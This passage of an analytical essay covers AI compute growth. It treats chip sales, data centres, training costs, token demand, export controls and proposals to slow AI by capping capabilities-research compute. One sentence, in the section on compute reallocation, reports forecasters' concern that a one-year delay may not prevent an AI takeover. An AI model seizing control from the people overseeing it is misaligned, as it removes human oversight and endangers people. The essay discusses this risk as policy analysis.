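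Total capacity has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in total, three times the total a year earlier. The computing power of the chips they sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI finds that the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

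If annual sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the total will soon grow at nearly the same rate. About 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were sold in 2025. Sales of 33 million in 2026 would multiply the total by 2.7, to 53 million, and the total would grow by a factor of 2.6 the next year.

A frontier company can grow faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, growing about fourfold a year. That was still only 10% to 15% of the chips in operation, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after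 five. From then on, their compute, including what they use for RL, could hardly grow faster than the world's total.

### Chips, power, data centres and money

Each physical input takes years to expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, also takes about two years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold worldwide would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts of electricity when they totalled a little over 15 million H100 equivalents, before counting the rest of the equipment.

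Builders have sometimes been faster than forecasters expected. The article on lead times gave an expected date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is more than twice as many as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre in November 2026.

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A run longer than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. If they then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4), unless companies make up the difference with more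 chips.

Money looks like the hardest limit. The cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5. Together, these make training compute grow about 5.2 times a year, with most of the growth coming from greater spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. With the yearly gains in performance per dollar, that would buy about 2.5 times as much compute each year, which is also the rate at which chip sales have grown.

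Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading companies can no longer raise their share, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

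### A worked forecast

Suppose a goal needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows by a factor c each year and methods add a factor m, the time it takes is

years = ln(10,000) / (ln c + ln m)

If compute grows by a factor of 4 a year (c = 4) and methods don't improve, effective compute takes 6.6 years to grow 10,000-fold. If better methods add another factor of 3 a year, it takes 3.7 years. All of these inputs are illustrative, including the 10,000, because nobody has measured how much effective compute superhuman coding needs.

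The next table starts from the 3.7-year forecast and changes one input at a time. The range for methods is Epoch AI's range for all training, 2 to 50 times a year. The range for the goal is a guess.

| Input | Low value | High value | Years with low value | Years with high value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth of compute | 2.5 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Yearly gain from methods | 2 | 50 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
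| Effective compute needed | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 1.9 | 5.6 |

The size of the goal matters most, because our estimate of it could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The gain from methods comes next, and the growth of compute matters least, though it is the only one of the three that anyone has measured well. A forecaster who tracks chip sales closely can therefore still miss the date by years.

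A slowdown in chip supply would also delay the forecast only slightly if methods keep improving. If compute grows fourfold a year for three years and then 2.5-fold a year, the forecast with better methods moves from 3.7 years to 3.9, because most of the required growth happens before the slowdown. Without better methods, it moves from 6.6 years to 8.5.

The formula treats compute and methods as independent, but the evidence on experiments suggests that they aren't. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats them as linked. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. If the growth rate of compute halved, compute would double each year instead of quadrupling. The 3.7-year forecast would then become 5.1 years if methods kept adding a factor of 3 a year, or 7.4 years if progress in methods slowed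 in proportion.

In the paper's supporting test, the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute within two families of open models. This supports one part of the paper's model, but two families of finished models are weak evidence about how a chip shortage would affect research into new methods.

### Demand for tokens

Chips are used to run models as well as train them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compared how much text the world's chips could generate with how much people wanted. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

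A chip answers a request in two steps. It first processes all the tokens in the prompt at once, at a rate limited by its arithmetic speed. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires fetching the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed is usually the limit. Epoch AI calculated how long each step takes and adjusted the results using 111 real test runs, which implied that chips reach about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum memory speed. Epoch also required that every user get at least 35 tokens a second.

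The result depends heavily on how much the model has to read:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Kind of request | Tokens the chips could write per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | General use | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Typical coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent session | 500 million |

This capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year. Long agent sessions, where reasoning models do their most valuable work, use it up fastest.

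Demand is harder to measure than supply. Epoch AI estimated its growth from the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million written tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

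Those ranges are too wide to show when a shortage would begin. Demand is already eight times capacity if engineers want 4 billion tokens a second for long sessions, but capacity is a hundred times demand if they want 200 million for short requests. Even then, with demand growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the surplus would last only a little over four years.

The growth figures are also less reliable than the supply estimate. They combine small models with large ones and tokens read with tokens written, and they include tokens from the summaries that Google adds to search results. Smaller models keep getting better, so customers may soon be able to do the same work with less compute. Demand for large models is probably outgrowing capacity at current prices, but tenfold growth may not continue.

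Prices and rationing also suggest that demand for compute exceeds supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, although each year's chips offer more performance per dollar. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding agent, Codex, reached four million developers a week.

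### Customers, training runs and experiments

A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers, training its next model and running its researchers' experiments. Serving customers brings in money that pays for later chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and in April it signed large supply deals with Amazon and Google. Using chips to serve customers now can therefore increase training compute a year or two later.

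A deal between xAI and Anthropic suggests that chips aren't equally scarce for every AI company. xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. xAI probably wouldn't rent so much compute to a competitor if compute were the main limit on its progress. It may have done so because it needed the money, and it was also expanding Colossus 2. But the simplest explanation is that Anthropic had better uses for the chips, because it had more customers or better methods.

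Laboratories have disclosed little about how they divide their compute. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, covering the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figures don't show how much compute served customers, or how research compute was split between final training runs and experiments. Data from a single week also can't show whether experiment compute grew along with the help from AI, as Tadepalli suggested.

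Anthropic warned against treating the 6% as a measure of effort. Safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so a large team can account for a small share of the total. AI's share of research likewise depends heavily on whether a company counts tasks or compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its research and development work in August, about twice the share of compute that AI-driven research had used in July.

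### Export controls as a test

If compute is the limit, taking chips away from a laboratory should slow it down. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a partial test of this. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

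The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The forecast comes from people with an interest in the rule, and nobody will know for months whether it was right. It is still informative because the company reportedly expected a delay rather than a complete stop.

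How strongly the forecast supports the compute argument depends on how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad, which isn't public. If releases wait for training runs to finish, losing half of Moonshot's chips would double the gap. If progress depends on research in the proportions Greenblatt uses, with an exponent of 0.45 on compute, Moonshot would have to lose almost 80% of its compute to halve its pace. If it stood to lose more than that, its forecast would imply that compute matters less than either calculation assumes.

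Chinese laboratories have kept fairly close despite having much less compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If compute grows fivefold a year, that puts China about 16 months behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity in October 2026. That comparison covers only cybersecurity and leaves out stronger models that the leading companies have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

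Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know which approaches worked, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. MIRI estimates that the compute a follower needs to match a given result falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a ninth of the leader's compute could match a result after about 6 to 10 months, close to the lag in cybersecurity, even if its own compute did not grow.

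So laboratories with little compute can follow, but this is weak evidence that they could lead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If they are right, a follower short of chips takes longer to catch up, and it can get only as far as the leader's progress allows.

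Parrack expects the American advantage in compute to become more valuable as AI improves, because chips can then run AI researchers and workers as well as experiments. China could weaken the advantage by pooling its chips or getting around the export controls.

### Moving compute away from research

Whether a government or an industry agreement could slow AI down by limiting chips depends on the same question. On 18 November 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a plan for doing so. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 AI companies use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. The rest would go to customers, safety research and similar uses.

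Each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours used. It would then classify the jobs, publish the totals and have an outside auditor check them. The plan relies on compute being easier to check than ideas or staff time. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

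Checking would still be hard, because a company could run research on unreported chips or label capabilities research as something else. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audit would fail if companies tried to cheat. They think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6%, which is large compared with a cap of 15%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up stricter and more lasting rules.

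This estimate assumes that the cut sets back progress in methods as far as it sets back compute. At the hypothetical company used as an example, 66% of compute contributes to capabilities. Cutting that share to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4, which is roughly one year of growth at 4 to 5 times a year. If methods kept adding a factor of 3 a year, effective compute would still grow 12 times a year, and the same cut would cause a delay of about 7 months rather than a full year.

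Methods would probably improve somewhat more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. With 23% of the compute and the same labour, research output falls to about 51% of its former level with Greenblatt's weights, or to 60% if labour replaces compute as easily as in Whitfill and Wu's first model. If labour and compute are strict complements, it falls to 23%. The delay would keep growing for as long as the cap lasted. The cap also covers the compute that AI systems use for capabilities research, so it would reduce AI labour as well as experiments, leaving only the work of human researchers unaffected.

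But a cap on the *share* of compute used for capabilities research doesn't stop that compute from growing. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one. By early 2028, a capped company could be using almost as much compute for capabilities research as it had before the cap. Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate is reasonable if compute is the main limit, and somewhat too high if ideas and human skill matter more than they assume.

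People who think AI labour is the scarcer input might prefer a deployment lag, which would require companies to use only models that are several months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on AI R&D compute about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag works better over the long term.

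Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions how much cutting capabilities research adds. In Gan's economic model, a company can take extra compute for safety research from its customers without changing the dates of new capabilities. Under a baseline limit on how much service customers may lose, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research turns compute into knowledge. If researchers and time limit safety work, as Anthropic's remark about its low use of compute suggests, extra chips would achieve less than in the model, and a delay would help more.
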